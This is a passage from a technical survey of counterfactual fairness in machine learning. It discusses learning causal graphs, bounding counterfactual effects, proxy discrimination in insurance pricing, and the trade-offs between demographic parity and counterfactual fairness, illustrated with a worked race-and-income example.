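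Their simulations show how much such errors matter. For each graph size, they generated 100 random graphs with linear equations and drew 1,000 rows from each. They fitted a predictor to the definite non-descendants and measured unfairness as the average gap between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions. The gap was zero when they used the correct partly directed graph. When they learned the graph from the data, it was 0.079 with 10 variables and 0.024 with 40. Deleting only $A$ from the inputs gave 0.203 and 0.074, so using the learned graphs left about a third to two fifths of that unfairness. The simulated data satisfied every assumption, so learning the graph from real data will usually be harder.

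A second predictor in these simulations also used the possible descendants, and a little outside knowledge made it much fairer. With 10 variables, its unfairness was 0.075 when the analyst supplied the direction of 10% of the undirected links, 0.023 at 30% and 0.018 at 60%.

Stronger assumptions can settle causal directions without outside knowledge. LiNGAM, a causal discovery method, assumes linear equations and hidden factors that do not follow a normal distribution. If $X$ causes $Y$ in such a model, the part of $Y$ that a regression on $X$ leaves unexplained is independent of $X$. This does not hold for the reverse regression, so comparing the two reveals the direction. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, used LiNGAM to find the feature that the sensitive attribute affects most, then varied that feature and the attribute together to search for inputs on which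 a model discriminates. This did significantly better than choosing features by correlation in 831 of 1,296 comparisons (64%), and results were similar in another 34%. Causal ranking therefore seems useful for finding unfair predictions, but the comparison did not test whether the inferred causal directions were right. Coding categories such as sex and occupation as numbers also does not make linear equations a good description of them.

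### Tests around the attribute

Learning a whole graph is wasteful if the only question is what descends from $A$. Su, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, sort the features using only the links at $A$ and some extra independence tests. They first find the parents of $A$, its children, and its neighbours by undirected links. They also list the cliques among the undirected neighbours, meaning the largest sets in which every member has a link to every other. The algorithm then runs as follows:

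1. Class the children as definite descendants and the parents as definite non-descendants.
2. For each other feature $X$, test whether $X$ is independent of $A$ given the parents. If it is, class $X$ as a definite non-descendant.
3. If not, test whether $X$ still depends on $A$ given the parents and all the undirected neighbours. Test the same given the parents and each clique in turn. If $X$ depends on $A$ in the test with all the neighbours, or in the tests with every one of the cliques, class it as a definite descendant.
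4. Class whatever remains as a possible descendant.

Some of the undirected neighbours may be causes of $A$. Two causes of $A$ with no link between them would make $A$ a collider, which we would have detected from the data, so the true causes among these neighbours must form a clique. Each clique is therefore a candidate set of causes. Once the real causes of $A$ are held fixed, only its descendants still depend on it, so a feature that depends on $A$ whichever clique the analyst holds fixed must be a descendant.

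Suppose that sex has undirected links to marital status and occupation, which are not linked to each other, and that arrows run from both to hours. Hours still depend on sex through occupation given marital status, and through marital status given occupation. Hours are therefore a definite descendant of sex, although marital status and occupation are each only possible descendants. At least one of the two must be an effect of sex, and both affect hours.

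The number of tests is at most the number of cliques plus two for each feature, so the method scales to data sets with many features. If $A$ has no parents and no undirected neighbours, steps 2 and 3 reduce to a single test of independence from $A$, which has the weaknesses already described.

### Bounds for features of unknown status

When a feature is only a possible descendant of the attribute, there is more than one possible counterfactual. In the income model, the unconstrained predictor gives the 40-year-old woman 35. If she were a man, the predictor would give 45 if sex causes occupation and 35 if it does not. An analyst who does not know whether sex causes occupation can report that the effect of changing her sex is between 0 and 10.

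Su and colleagues do this for the probability of a prediction $y$ in a group of people with attribute $a$ and known features $z$. Let $D_1, D_2, \dots$ be the candidate sets of caused features, one for each way of deciding the doubtful cases, and let $D_k(a')$ be the values that the features in $D_k$ would take if $A$ were $a'$. Their upper bound is

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid a, z) \le \frac{1}{P(a, z)} \sum_{x \setminus z} P(a, x)\, \max_k P(\hat{Y} = y \mid a', D_k(a'), x \setminus D_k)$$

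where the sum runs over the features outside $z$, and $x \setminus D_k$ are the features that keep their observed values. The lower bound has a minimum in place of the maximum. If $z$ contains $h$ possible descendants, there are $2^h$ candidate sets, usually far fewer than the number of possible graphs. Because the maximum is inside the sum, different terms can use different candidate sets, so the bounds may be wider than any single graph would allow.

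They tried the bounds on simulated data with 20 variables and 40 arrows, where they could calculate the true effect of changing the attribute. The four groups are the combinations of two yes/no features:

| Group | Lower bound | True effect | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.446 |
| 2 | −0.098 | −0.055 | 0.188 |
| 3 | −0.023 | 0.211 | 0.232 |
| 4 | −0.102 | 0.146 | 0.197 |

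All four intervals contain the true effect, but three also contain zero. In group 3, an analyst could not tell a fair model from one in which the attribute changes the probability by 21 percentage points. Su and colleagues therefore alter some predictions at random so that both bounds on the effect lie within 0.05 of zero, giving up as little accuracy as they can.

The bounds account for uncertainty about which features $A$ causes, but not about the value a caused feature would have taken for a particular person if $A$ had been different. The method estimates that value by regression on $A$. This estimate has the problem Silva raised, because no data set shows how closely a person's two possible values are related.

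### Wrong and missing arrows

Finite samples and false assumptions can also produce wrong arrows. Su and colleagues simulated this by randomly deleting or reversing arrows in a known graph, again with 20 variables and 40 arrows, at error rates from 20% to 60%. They compared their local method with two methods that rely on the whole graph. One uses only definite non-descendants, and the other limits the average effect of intervening on $A$. Accuracy and fairness fell for all three as the error rate rose, but much less for the local method.

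Much of this advantage probably comes from spreading the errors evenly. With 40 arrows among 20 variables, an average of four touch the sensitive attribute $A$. At a 20% error rate, eight arrows are wrong, but on average fewer than one of those touches $A$, and the others barely affect a method that looks only around $A$. Hidden shared causes and selection are less evenly spread, and in the Adult and COMPAS data they affect the links between $A$ and features such as age.

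Su and colleagues introduce another error when they handle real data. After learning a graph, they delete any arrow that points into sex or race, reasoning that nothing in the data causes them. If the algorithm returns an arrow from occupation to sex, its direction is wrong, but the link is in the data. Reversing the arrow would keep the link, while deleting it can make occupation look unaffected by sex. They then pick one of the remaining graphs at random and treat it as the truth, so their fairness scores on real data measure agreement with a graph that may be wrong.

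### Features that may carry the influence

Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, dispense with the graph and ask which features an analyst can safely add to a data set. The analyst first names the admissible features, through which $A$ may legitimately influence the prediction. In a loan application these might be the type and length of the loan. Two rounds of tests follow:

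1. Keep a feature if it is independent of $A$ given some subset of the admissible features, including the empty subset.
2. Among the rest, keep a feature if it is independent of the outcome $Y$ given the admissible features and those already kept. Such a feature may reveal $A$, but the best possible predictor gives it no weight.

Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that the second round is safe only if the trained model is close to the best possible one. Their fairness requirement is also weaker than counterfactual fairness. The distribution of predictions must stay the same when one intervenes on $A$ while holding the admissible features fixed, so the requirement constrains group results rather than each person's prediction.

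The result depends mostly on which features are chosen as admissible. For the Adult data, Galhotra and colleagues treat weekly hours, occupation, age and education as admissible. Three of these four are on Kim and colleagues' list of features that sex causes, so a predictor limited to non-caused features would exclude them. The two approaches differ on whether sex may influence a prediction through a person's occupation, and independence tests cannot settle that.

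The tests also reject some harmless features. Suppose that sex and family wealth both influence occupation, which is admissible, and that occupation and family wealth both influence savings. Savings then depend on sex overall, because sex affects occupation, but also among people in the same occupation. If women face barriers to an occupation, the women in it will tend to come from wealthier families than the men, and so have more savings. Round 1 therefore rejects savings, although sex affects them only through an admissible feature. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that their tests miss harmless features like this, which an intervention would reveal, and leave finding tests that can identify them to future work.

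Testing many features one at a time also produces false alarms, about ten in 1,000 independent features at the 1% level. Galhotra and colleagues therefore test features in groups, accept the whole group if it is independent of $A$, and otherwise split it in half and repeat. If only five of 1,000 features depend on $A$, this takes on the order of 50 tests for each set of admissible features. However, testing a large group can miss a weak dependence in one feature and so let an unfair feature in.

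### Averaging over uncertain graphs

Another way to handle an uncertain graph is to check whether the conclusion holds across many graphs. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) resample the data with replacement, learn a partly directed graph from each resample, and list every fully directed graph it allows. They fit linear equations to each, compute counterfactuals for the people in a test set, and count how many of a model's predictions switch when $A$ changes. The spread of this count across graphs gives a confidence interval.

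Valério and colleagues resampled the COMPAS data 100 times and, without using any outside knowledge, obtained 57 different partly directed graphs and 1,061 fully directed ones. Requiring race, age and sex to come before the other features, with no arrows among themselves, reduced these counts to 29 and 352. Under this requirement, 42% of a random forest's predictions that a white defendant would not reoffend switched when they changed the defendant's race to African American (interval 41.7% to 42.3%).

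An interval that narrow can inspire too much confidence, because it leaves out any doubt about the ordering. In a simulation with two features, Valério and colleagues required only that $A$ come first, and 58% of a logistic regression's negative predictions switched, with an interval from 50% to 67%. Forbidding the arrow from $A$ to one of the features reduced this to 0.4%, with an interval from 0 to 7%. On the Adult data, their audit pointed to no discrimination, with high uncertainty, until they supplied a similar ordering. It then found, with high confidence, unfairness to women. The ordering is sensible, since occupation does not cause sex, but it is a human judgement, and the audit's result depended on it.

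### Asking a language model

Anderson and colleagues use a language model to make this judgement. They give it a person's record and ask what the record would have looked like if the person's race had been different, instructing it to change only features that race could plausibly affect and to avoid stereotypes. In principle this is finer-grained than classifying whole columns as caused or not caused by race, because the model can change the number of prior offences for one defendant and not for another.

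Anderson and colleagues checked the language model's answers by learning a graph from each data set with LiNGAM and discarding every answer that contradicted it. This removed 32% of the 398 answers for the infection data and 23% of the 3,696 for COMPAS. These percentages are not the language model's error rates, because the graph may be wrong. All the predictors in the infection data are yes/no columns, which LiNGAM's linear equations describe badly, and Anderson and colleagues warn that hidden shared causes can make its output unreliable. The language model was also small (Llama 3 with eight billion parameters), so the results are weak evidence of how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do. Comparing the answers with lists drawn up by people who know the courts or the clinic would be a better test.

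## What each choice of features does to a prediction

Analysts who agree on which features the sensitive attribute causes can still build predictors that make different predictions for the same person. A small example with invented numbers shows how much those predictions can differ.

Let $A$ be race, with 1 for the group that employers favour and 0 for the other group, and suppose that each is half the population. Let $R$ score the prosperity of a person's birthplace. Race does not cause birthplace, but the parents' ancestry influences both. Within each group $R$ is normally distributed with variance 1, and its average is 1 in the favoured group and 0 in the other. The caused feature $D$ scores the person's job, and $Y$ is income:

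$$D = 2A + U_D \qquad\qquad Y = R + D + U_Y$$

The hidden factors $U_D$ and $U_Y$ are standard normal and independent of everything else. Changing a person's race from 0 to 1 would raise their job score by 2 and their income by 2, and would not change their birthplace. The average incomes of the two groups differ by 3 rather than 2 because the favoured group also tends to come from more prosperous places.

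Take a person with $A = 1$, $R = 1.5$ and $D = 2.5$. Their hidden factor is $U_D = 2.5 - 2 = 0.5$, so with $A = 0$ their job score would have been 0.5. Some of the predictors below use $p(R)$, the probability that someone born in a place with score $R$ has $A = 1$. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(R) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R - 0.5)}}$$

which is 73% for this person and 27% for someone with $R = -0.5$.

| Predictor | This person | Same person with $A = 0$ | Squared error | Group gap | Change when $A$ flips |
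|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R + D$ | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2 |
| $R + 2p(R)$ | 2.96 | 2.96 | 2.80 | 1.41 | 0 |
| $R + U_D + 2p(R)$ | 3.46 | 3.46 | 1.80 | 1.41 | 0 |
| $R + U_D + 1$ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| $(R - A) + U_D + 1.5$ | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 1 |

The squared error is the average of $(Y - \hat{Y})^2$ over the population. The group gap is the average prediction for people with $A = 1$ minus the average for people with $A = 0$. The last column shows how far one person's prediction moves when $A$ and all the variables it affects change. No predictor can have an error below 1, the variance of $U_Y$. Predicting the average income of 1.5 for everyone gives an error of 5.25.

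The predictor $R + D$ gives the best forecast. Like the unconstrained predictor in the income model, it includes the whole effect of the attribute without using the attribute as an input.

A model trained on $R$ alone, without $D$, predicts $R + 2p(R)$, since people with a given birthplace score have an average job score of $2p(R)$. The error rises to 2.80, of which 1 comes from $U_Y$, 1 from losing $U_D$, and 0.80 from not knowing the person's race. Adding $U_D$ back changes the prediction to $R + U_D + 2p(R)$ and removes the error from losing $U_D$, but real data may not allow the analyst to recover $U_D$.

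### How the effect of race comes back through birthplace

Both predictors that contain $p(R)$ are counterfactually fair, because they use only quantities that race does not change. But their group gap is 1.41, and birthplace itself accounts for only 1 of that. The other 0.41 is part of the effect of race on jobs. People from prosperous places are more likely to belong to the favoured group, and people in that group have better jobs, so a model trained to predict income overstates the effect of birthplace. For example, a linear regression on $R$ and $U_D$ gives $R$ a weight of 1.4, although one more unit of $R$ adds only 1 to anyone's income.

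Insurance researchers have a formula for the mechanism. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, consider an insurer that deletes a protected characteristic and predicts claims from the remaining features $x$. If $\mu(x, a)$ is the expected outcome for someone with features $x$ and attribute $a$, the resulting price is

$$\mu(x) = \sum_a \mu(x, a)\, P(A = a \mid x)$$

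The last factor is a guess at the deleted characteristic. Lindholm and colleagues call the result proxy discrimination. With $R$ and $U_D$ as the features in the example, $\mu(x, a) = R + U_D + 2a$, so the person above has an expected income of 4 if they belong to the favoured group and 2 if not. Weighting these by 73% and 27% gives 3.46, which is the prediction $R + U_D + 2p(R)$.

Averaging each person's two values using the groups' shares of the whole population as weights, instead of a guess at the person's group, removes the proxy. The shares are equal here, so a person with values 4 and 2 gets 3, and the predictor becomes $R + U_D + 1$. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) defines its fair premium by this averaging, with the population shares as the most natural weights. The group gap falls to 1, and opinions differ on whether the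 remaining gap is acceptable. The error rises from 1.80 to 2.00 because the predictor no longer uses the proxy.

The proxy raises the prediction for some people outside the favoured group and lowers it for some people in it. Someone with $A = 0$, $R = 1.5$ and $U_D = 0.5$ also gets a prediction of 3.46, against an expected income of 2. Someone with $A = 1$ from a place with $R = -0.5$ gets 0.54 instead of the 1 that everyone gets under equal weights. Counterfactual fairness permits this, because changing either person's race would not change where they were born. Checking for counterfactual fairness does not reveal these effects, so an analyst who objects to them has to rule them out separately.

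If the insurer keeps $D$ itself, the averaging formula does not remove the effect of race that passes through $D$. Given job and birthplace, race makes no further difference to income, so $\mu(R, D, a)$ is $R + D$ for both values of $a$, and averaging also gives $R + D$. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes the discrimination-free premium as removing both the direct and the indirect causal effects of the sensitive attribute. In the example, this is true only if the analyst first drops $D$ or replaces it with $U_D$. Dropping $D$ gives $R + 1$, with an error of 3 and a gap of 1.

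### What happens when every trace of race is removed

The predictor $(R - A) + U_D + 1.5$ has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) derives the most accurate predictor that satisfies demographic parity when the sensitive attribute is available at prediction time. Its predictions follow the Wasserstein barycenter of the best unconstrained forecast's distributions in each group. For a single number such as income, this barycenter averages the groups' values at each rank.

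For the person in the example the calculation takes three steps:

1. The best forecast, $R + D$, gives 4. That is 1 above the average of 3 for the favoured group.
2. Someone at the same rank in the other group, where the average is 0, has a forecast of 1.
3. The average of 4 and 1 is 2.5.

Doing this for everyone produces $(R - A) + U_D + 1.5$, so no predictor with demographic parity can have an error below 3.25 in this model.

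This predictor is not counterfactually fair. If this person had $A = 0$, their birthplace would still score 1.5, but the predictor would no longer subtract 1 from it, and the prediction would be 3.5. Belonging to the favoured group lowers this person's prediction by one unit. Two people from the same place with the same $U_D$ get different predictions because they are of different races.

The subtraction treats the difference in birthplace as if race had caused it. Subtracting a group average is right for $D$, where $D - 2A$ recovers the hidden factor, but wrong for $R$, where $R - A$ adjusts for an effect that race did not have. Even for $D$, it is right only because the equation keeps a person's hidden factor the same under either race, an assumption that Silva points out. Parity alone does not distinguish a difference that the attribute causes from one that is only correlated with it.

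Parity and counterfactual fairness can conflict even when every difference between the groups is causal. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) generated data in which a hidden ability $V$ lies between 0 and 1, and a feature $X$ equals $V$ plus noise in one group and $-V$ plus noise in the other. Changing a person's group therefore moves $X$ by $2V$, which ranges from 0 to 2. A method that enforces parity corrects everyone by the average, 1, so it removed only three quarters of the original model's counterfactual unfairness. The paper's proposed method removed all of it.

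In that test, the parity method was more accurate. Its root-mean-square error was 85 times that of the unconstrained model, compared with 101 times for the counterfactually fair method. These multiples are large only because the outcome had almost no noise. In the birthplace example, parity is less accurate, with an error of 3.25 compared with at most 2 for the counterfactually fair predictors that use $U_D$. This is because parity there also requires removing a difference that race did not cause.

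Generali Lince and colleagues also prove that counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity among people with the same hidden ability, if that ability is independent of the attribute and the analyst can calculate it from the features and the attribute. The corresponding condition here is demographic parity among people with the same $R$ and $U_D$. The first three fair predictors in the table satisfy it, but $(R - A) + U_D + 1.5$ does not.

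Meeting both requirements is possible but makes the prediction much less accurate. Predicting $U_D + 1.5$ leaves birthplace out, has no group gap and does not change when $A$ flips. Its error is 4.25, not much lower than the error from predicting the same income for everyone.

### Keeping information from the caused features

In the example the analyst can calculate $U_D$ exactly. In practice it is an estimate, and a predictor limited to $R$ and that estimate may lose useful information that $D$ contains. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, propose inputs that retain some of it:

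1. Infer the person's hidden factors and recompute the features under every other value of $A$, as for any counterfactual.
2. Combine the real and counterfactual features with a symmetric function, meaning one that ignores the order of its inputs, such as the average.
3. Train any model on the result together with the hidden factors.

For the person above, the real job score is 2.5, the counterfactual score is 0.5, and the average is 1.5. If the person had been of the other race, the two scores would be swapped and the average would still be 1.5. Any model trained on these inputs therefore returns the same prediction in both cases, which proves that the method satisfies counterfactual fairness. The method needs no penalty during training, because no choice of weights can make the model violate this criterion.

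A variant covers cases where the analyst regards some routes from the attribute to the outcome as legitimate. Features that lie on no unfair route keep their observed values, and only the others go through the averaging. If the analyst accepted the route through education but not the one through occupation, the counterfactual occupation would be the one a person with the same education would have had under the other value of $A$.

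In the example, the average job score is $U_D + 1$, so it adds nothing to $U_D$. The most accurate model on these inputs is again $R + U_D + 2p(R)$, so the method does nothing about the proxy. The averaged features can improve on a predictor using $R$ and the hidden factors only if the estimated hidden factors miss something or the model is too simple to use them well. On the Adult income data, where a neural network estimated the hidden factors, Zuo, Khalili and Zhang reached an accuracy of 79.5%, against 76.0% for the predictor without the averaged features. With a different causal model for the same data, the figures were 79.3% and 78.6%, so the benefit depended on the model used to generate the counterfactuals. Their method, like that of Kusner and colleagues, requires the causal model to be known and correct.

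### The smallest possible loss of accuracy

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, ask how much accuracy counterfactual fairness must cost, whatever method is used. They make two assumptions:

- The hidden factors $U$ are independent of $A$.
- Given $A$, the features and the hidden factors determine each other exactly, so each person has a single counterfactual.

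Let $\phi^*(x, a)$ be the best unconstrained prediction for a person with features $x$ and attribute $a$, and let $x_{1-a}$ be the features that person would have with the other attribute. Zhou and colleagues prove that the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor is

$$\phi_{CF}(x, a) = P(A = a)\,\phi^*(x, a) + P(A = 1 - a)\,\phi^*(x_{1-a}, 1 - a)$$

The proof holds the hidden factors fixed. A fair predictor must then give the same number to people with $A = 0$ and people with $A = 1$. The number with the smallest average squared error is the average of the best predictions for the two groups, weighted by how common each group is.

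The extra error follows from the same reasoning. For squared error it is

$$\text{Var}(A)\cdot E_U\!\left[\left(E[Y \mid U, A = 1] - E[Y \mid U, A = 0]\right)^2\right]$$

which is the variance of the attribute times the average squared effect of the attribute on the outcome. When the task is classification and the loss is cross-entropy, the extra loss is the mutual information between $A$ and $Y$ given $U$. That measures how much knowing a person's attribute would help to predict the outcome if the hidden factors were already known. These are lower limits for any counterfactually fair predictor, not properties of one algorithm. A model trained on the hidden factors alone would reach the same limit with enough data. In their simulations Zhou and colleagues found that the averaging method had a lower error than both that model and the representation of Zuo, Khalili and Zhang. Since all three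 share the same limit here, the difference has to come from how well each one learns from a finite sample.

Generali Lince and colleagues generated data that satisfy both assumptions, so the data provide a check. The attribute has an effect of $2V$ and a variance of one quarter, so the extra squared error is the average of $V^2$, or one third. The root-mean-square error should therefore be 100 times that of the unconstrained model, and they measured 101 times.

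When the groups differ in size, the formula doesn't show which group gets the less accurate predictions. Suppose the favoured group were 10% of the population and race still added 2 to the job score. The extra error would be $0.09 \times 4 = 0.36$, much less than with equal groups. But the fair prediction would be 0.2 too high on average for the majority and 1.8 too low for the favoured minority.

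### Testing the assumptions on the example

For the person with $A = 1$, the formula averages the real prediction of 4 and the counterfactual prediction of 2 to get 3. For everyone, it gives $R + U_D + 1$. The formula for the extra error gives $\frac{1}{4} \times 2^2 = 1$, which is consistent with the total error of 2 in the table. But $R + U_D + 2p(R)$ is also counterfactually fair and has a lower error of 1.80, so the theorem does not give the best fair predictor here.

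The second assumption holds, since $U_D = D - 2A$. The first one fails. The hidden factors in the theorem include whatever determines birthplace, and that is correlated with race. The proof uses independence when it weights the two predictions by $P(A = a)$. Among people with the same hidden factors, the right weights are $P(A = a \mid U)$, which in this model means $p(R)$ and $1 - p(R)$. With those weights the formula returns $R + U_D + 2p(R)$, and the extra error becomes

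$$E_U\!\left[\text{Var}(A \mid U)\left(E[Y \mid U, A = 1] - E[Y \mid U, A = 0]\right)^2\right] = 4\,E[p(R)(1 - p(R))] \approx 0.80$$

as the table shows. The original weights are still useful. They cost a little accuracy and prevent birthplace from standing in for race, as the insurance formula does, so an analyst may well prefer the predictor that the theorem wrongly calls optimal.

Assuming independence also hides the differences between the predictors. If birthplace had the same distribution in both groups, $p(R)$ would be one half for everyone, with no group average to subtract from $R$. The predictors $R + U_D + 2p(R)$, $R + U_D + 1$ and the parity predictor would then be identical, with an error of 2, no group gap and no change when $A$ flips. Papers that assume independence therefore cannot show what happens to correlated features, and the assumption fails in the Adult and COMPAS data.

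Zhou and colleagues also examine errors in the estimated counterfactuals. If the estimated counterfactual features are never further than $\varepsilon$ from the true ones, and the best predictor changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the features, then flipping $A$ changes the prediction by at most $L\varepsilon$ on average. Suppose the analyst believes that race adds 1.5 to the job score when it really adds 2. The averaged predictor is then $R + U_D + 1.25$ for people with $A = 1$ and $R + U_D + 0.75$ for people with $A = 0$, so flipping $A$ changes it by 0.5, which equals the limit.

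The prediction that underestimates the effect of race has an error of 1.56, lower than the 2.00 of the correct version, because it still contains part of that effect. If the analyst instead believed that the effect was 2.5, the prediction would again change by 0.5, in the other direction, and the error would be 2.56. Comparing accuracy on the data would favour the underestimate, so accuracy is a bad guide to whether the counterfactuals are right.

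The loss can also be split between the routes that link race to income. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) defines the extra loss from removing each causal route and shows that these losses add up to the total. In the example, going from $R + D$ to the parity predictor adds 2.25 to the loss. Removing the effect through jobs first adds 1, and then removing the link through birthplace adds 1.25. In the opposite order, removing birthplace adds 0.25 and removing jobs adds 2. The increase from each route depends on the order because the error squares the sum of the two differences. On several real data sets, the paper finds fairness and accuracy "almost always in tension".

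### When the fair predictor is the most accurate one

All these costs come from measuring accuracy against recorded outcomes. If the records are biased, a predictor that reproduces them well may be worse at predicting in an unbiased population. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, give conditions under which the fair predictor wins. They take the counterfactually fair predictor with the lowest error on the biased data and prove that it also has the lowest error of all predictors on a population without selection, in either of two cases:

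- Selection on predictors: the data covers people whom their features and attribute brought into it. An example is a bank that has loan records only for people who chose it, when that choice depends on their finances and their group.
- Selection on the label: the data covers people whom their outcome and attribute brought into it, and the outcome is equally common in the data and in the population. An example is a set of laboratory results, where sick people and people of higher social status are more likely to have had the test.

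A fair predictor can use only the features $R$ that $A$ does not affect, so the proof depends on how those features relate to the outcome $Y$. Under selection on predictors, $R$ already accounts for any link between $A$ and $Y$, so the chance of each outcome given $R$ is the same in the data and in the population. Under selection on the label, that chance follows by Bayes' rule from how $R$ is distributed among people with each outcome and how common each outcome is. Selection does not change the first, and the extra condition keeps the second the same in the data and in the population.

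The theorem also assumes that nothing causes both $A$ and another variable in the model, and that the link between $A$ and $Y$ is "purely spurious", so that changing a person's attribute would not change their outcome. For the second assumption, Anthis and Veitch require that the remaining features add no information about $Y$ once $A$ and the features it does not affect are known.

The birthplace example breaks both. Ancestry causes both race and birthplace, and changing a person's race would change their income by 2. Whether the conclusion survives depends on which population counts as unbiased:

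- In a population where birthplace and race are unrelated but employers still favour one group, $R + D$ remains the best forecast, with an error of 1. Every counterfactually fair predictor does worse, so the trade-off remains.
- In a population where employers stopped favouring anyone and every job score were $U_D + 1$, the predictor $R + U_D + 1$ would have an error of 1, the lowest possible. The predictor $R + U_D + 2p(R)$, the best fair one on the original data, would have an error of 1.20, because it would still give people from prosperous places credit for a racial advantage that no longer existed.

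In the second population, $R + D$ would also have an error of 1, and it would be counterfactually fair because race would no longer affect jobs. The example therefore doesn't support the idea that a fair predictor generally forecasts better in a fairer world. That idea is plausible when the bias lies in who was included in the data or how the outcome was recorded, but much less so when the attribute has changed people's circumstances, as it usually has with jobs and education.

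*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) agrees with Anthis and Veitch. It attributes the trade-off between accuracy and fairness to test data that is as biased as the training data, and cites earlier work in which researchers simulated fair labels for the test set and found that accuracy rose with fairness. It proposes altering the data before training to approximate a fairer world. The result then depends on how the analyst describes that world, and the two populations above show how much that description matters.

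Anthis and Veitch tried their theorem on the Adult income data with a simulated attribute. Half of the people had $A = 1$, and most of those had their recorded race changed to "Other" to imitate an effect of the attribute on a feature. They then introduced a bias into the training data and compared predictors on the biased data and on the original population:

| Bias in the training data | Model using $A$, biased data | Fair model, biased data | Model using $A$, original population | Fair model, original population |
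|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on the label | 87.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.6% |
| Selection on predictors | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Wrongly recorded outcomes | 82.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% |

When the data was selected on the label, the fair model did worse on the biased data but better on the original population, where it matched a model trained directly on that population (86.6%). When the data was selected on predictors, the models performed almost equally well. The theorem does not cover wrongly recorded outcomes, and in that case the fair model reached only 82.0%, compared with 86.7% for direct training. The simulation built the "purely spurious" link into the data, so it confirms the theorem but does not show how often real data meets its conditions.

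The same framework shows when counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a group requirement. Assuming no effects cancel exactly, Anthis and Veitch prove that counterfactual fairness coincides with demographic parity only if no open path connects the attribute to the features it does not affect. A shared cause creates such a path, which is why the two differ in the birthplace example. Under selection on the label, counterfactual fairness coincides instead with equalised odds, which requires predictions to be independent of the attribute among people with the same outcome. Under selection on predictors, it coincides with calibration, which requires the outcome to be independent of the attribute among people with the same prediction.

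Their fair model resembles the averaged predictor of Zhou and colleagues, but it leaves all the other features unchanged when it varies $A$. It trains a model on the features and $A$, computes a prediction with $A$ set to each value, and averages the two predictions. Under the "purely spurious" assumption this is counterfactually fair, because the caused features have no influence on the prediction once the model has $A$ and $R$. But in the birthplace example it returns $R + D$, which changes by 2 when race changes. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by recomputing the job score before they average.

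## The dispute over using correlated features

A counterfactually fair predictor that uses birthplace can still give one race higher predictions on average, which demographic parity forbids. Researchers disagree about whether a fair predictor may do this. Later proposals leave the choice to the people responsible for the model, and most of them also permit some features that the sensitive attribute causes.

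### The two positions

Those who would permit correlated features argue that removing their influence means treating similar people differently, as the parity predictor does with people from the same birthplace. If defendants of one race are younger on average and risk scores use age, equalising the scores across races requires giving a 20-year-old of that race a lower score than an otherwise identical 20-year-old of another race.

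People who hold this view don't have to accept unequal results. Silva describes counterfactual fairness as a filter on the information that reaches a predictor, one that an institution can combine with other goals. A university could make counterfactually fair predictions of applicants' grades and then set a minimum intake of students from a disadvantaged background. The adjustment would be part of the admissions rule, where applicants can see it and argue about it.

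The main objection to using correlated features is redlining, the practice of refusing loans because of where applicants live, which Plečko and Bareinboim use as an example of a harmful correlation. Under their assumption that race does not cause zip code, a lender who redlines satisfies counterfactual fairness, but the same lender violates it if housing segregation justifies an arrow from race to neighbourhood in the causal graph. Whether counterfactual fairness rules out redlining therefore depends on an arrow that careful researchers draw differently. Checking for demographic parity would reveal the gap in lending without a causal graph.

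There is also a moral argument for parity, because the shared causes that link race to address, wealth and schooling often include past discrimination. If a bank refuses an applicant because of their address, the refusal harms them just as much whether the discrimination behind it was against them or their grandparents.

Parity is weak because it constrains only group totals. In an example from Plečko and Bareinboim, a company gives applicants a test on which men and women do equally well. It hires all the high-scoring men and half of the low-scoring men, but all the low-scoring women and half of the high-scoring women. Parity holds exactly because the company hires 75% of each sex, yet it would have hired every rejected high-scoring woman if she had been a man.

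### Whether the two requirements coincide

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are nearly equivalent. They assume that the hidden factors must be independent of the sensitive attribute, since otherwise a person's inherent worthiness would depend on race or sex. They then prove one result going from counterfactual fairness to demographic parity and another going the other way.

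The first result is that counterfactual fairness implies parity. Silva agrees that this holds for predictors that use only hidden factors independent of $A$. An appendix by Kusner and colleagues gives a more general condition, which requires that the features and the attribute determine the hidden factors and that any observed feature in the predictor be independent of $A$ given those factors. A non-caused feature such as birthplace violates the second requirement when it is correlated with race. Rosenblatt and Witter avoid the problem by assuming that the attribute influences every observed feature, so there are no non-caused features.

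The second result is that anyone can turn a predictor that satisfies parity into a counterfactually fair one. The proof treats the prediction as the hidden factor and has the new predictor return that factor. Parity makes the factor independent of $A$, and changing $A$ does not alter it. In the hiring example, the hidden factor would be "gets hired", with a frequency of 75% in each sex, and the company's rule would count as counterfactually fair, even though the rejected high-scoring woman would have got the job as a man. Silva argues that the proof wrongly treats a mathematical construct as a cause.

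Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that their theorem lets them build whatever causal model they like. They also cite work by Nilforoshan and colleagues showing that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the model is specified. Rosenblatt and Witter's theorem is therefore correct but weak, because a causal model is supposed to describe how people's features came about.

Silva's counterexample with the correlation $\rho$ applies even when the analyst knows that $A$ shares no causes with the features. In that case, parity implies counterfactual fairness only if each person's hidden factor stays the same when $A$ changes, which no experiment can test.

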